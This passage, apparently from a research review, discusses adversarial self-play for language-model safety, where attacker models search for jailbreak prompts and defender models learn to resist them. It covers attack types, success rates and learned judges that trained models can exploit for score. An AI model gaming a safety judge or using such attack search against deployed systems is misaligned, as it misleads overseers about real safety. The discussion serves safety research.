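*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes. The attacker settles on a few strategies that work well, and the defender forgets how to handle earlier attacks as it adapts to new ones. Each problem worsens the other, because a defender trained on a narrow set of attacks lets the attacker return to old ones.

Yu and colleagues' method divides attacks into 120 types by combining 12 categories of harm with 10 styles, and rewards the attacker for using neglected types. It also stores successful attacks and keeps testing the defender on them. It estimates the danger of each stored attack from how often it has worked, giving recent tests more weight, and one refusal isn't enough to remove an attack. Yu and colleagues report that the defender resists unfamiliar attacks better than with earlier methods, and that the attacker produces a wider range of attacks.

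A weak attacker also limits what the defender can learn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter defender became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one its own size. The smaller attacker had evidently missed weaknesses that the larger one found.

### Assumptions that games meet more easily

In poker, the rules define every action an opponent can take. No comparable list exists for language models, since an attacker may use other languages, long conversations, images or documents that the model reads. Even plain text can't be searched completely, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens. The 120 prompt types in *DACE* make coverage measurable, but a defender that handles examples of every type may still fail on another prompt of the same type.

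Researchers therefore have to choose an uncertainty set. Paulus and colleagues limited theirs to text that people can read, reasoning that other filters can catch unreadable attacks. AdvGame's defender did far better than Self-RedTeam's against two attackers that write readable text, but slightly worse against one that produces unreadable text. That attacker succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam's.

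Games like Go also have rules that determine exactly who won, whereas a learned judge of harm can be wrong, and both players train to get good scores from it. Paulus and colleagues argue that if the attacker's reward were simply the reverse of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish. To win in their setup, the attacker must instead get the defender to give a harmful answer to a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

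Paulus and colleagues also found that attack success on one benchmark rose from 4.7% to 14.1% when the judge scored each response separately instead of choosing the better of two. They see this as support for the idea that models can exploit separate scores more easily.

Even at AdvGame's exact equilibrium, a model can still respond harmfully if the judge is unreliable, because the training objective penalises moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt half the time. With the penalty used in the experiments, the equilibrium probability of a harmful response is negligible if the judge prefers the safe response in 95% of comparisons, but about 12% if the judge prefers it in only 55%.

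Liu and colleagues tested whether their defender had only learned to score well with the judge used in training. Judges not used in training also rated it as safer than before, which suggests that much of the gain was real. This result doesn't show that the judges agree on the unusual responses a strong attacker would look for.

Self-play can work without a learned judge when answers are easy to check. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, trained one role to insert errors into partly worked solutions and the other to recover and reach the known correct answer. Checking against known answers gives a reliable score for reasoning, but few questions about harm have a known correct answer.

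Even with a perfect judge, nobody can calculate a best response over all prompts, so the success rates above are lower bounds on the worst case. They also average over many harmful requests, while the attacker in Liu and colleagues' theorem can send whichever prompt works best. If safe responses earn 0 and unsafe ones −1, a single prompt that always produces an unsafe response raises the defender's exploitability to 1, the maximum.
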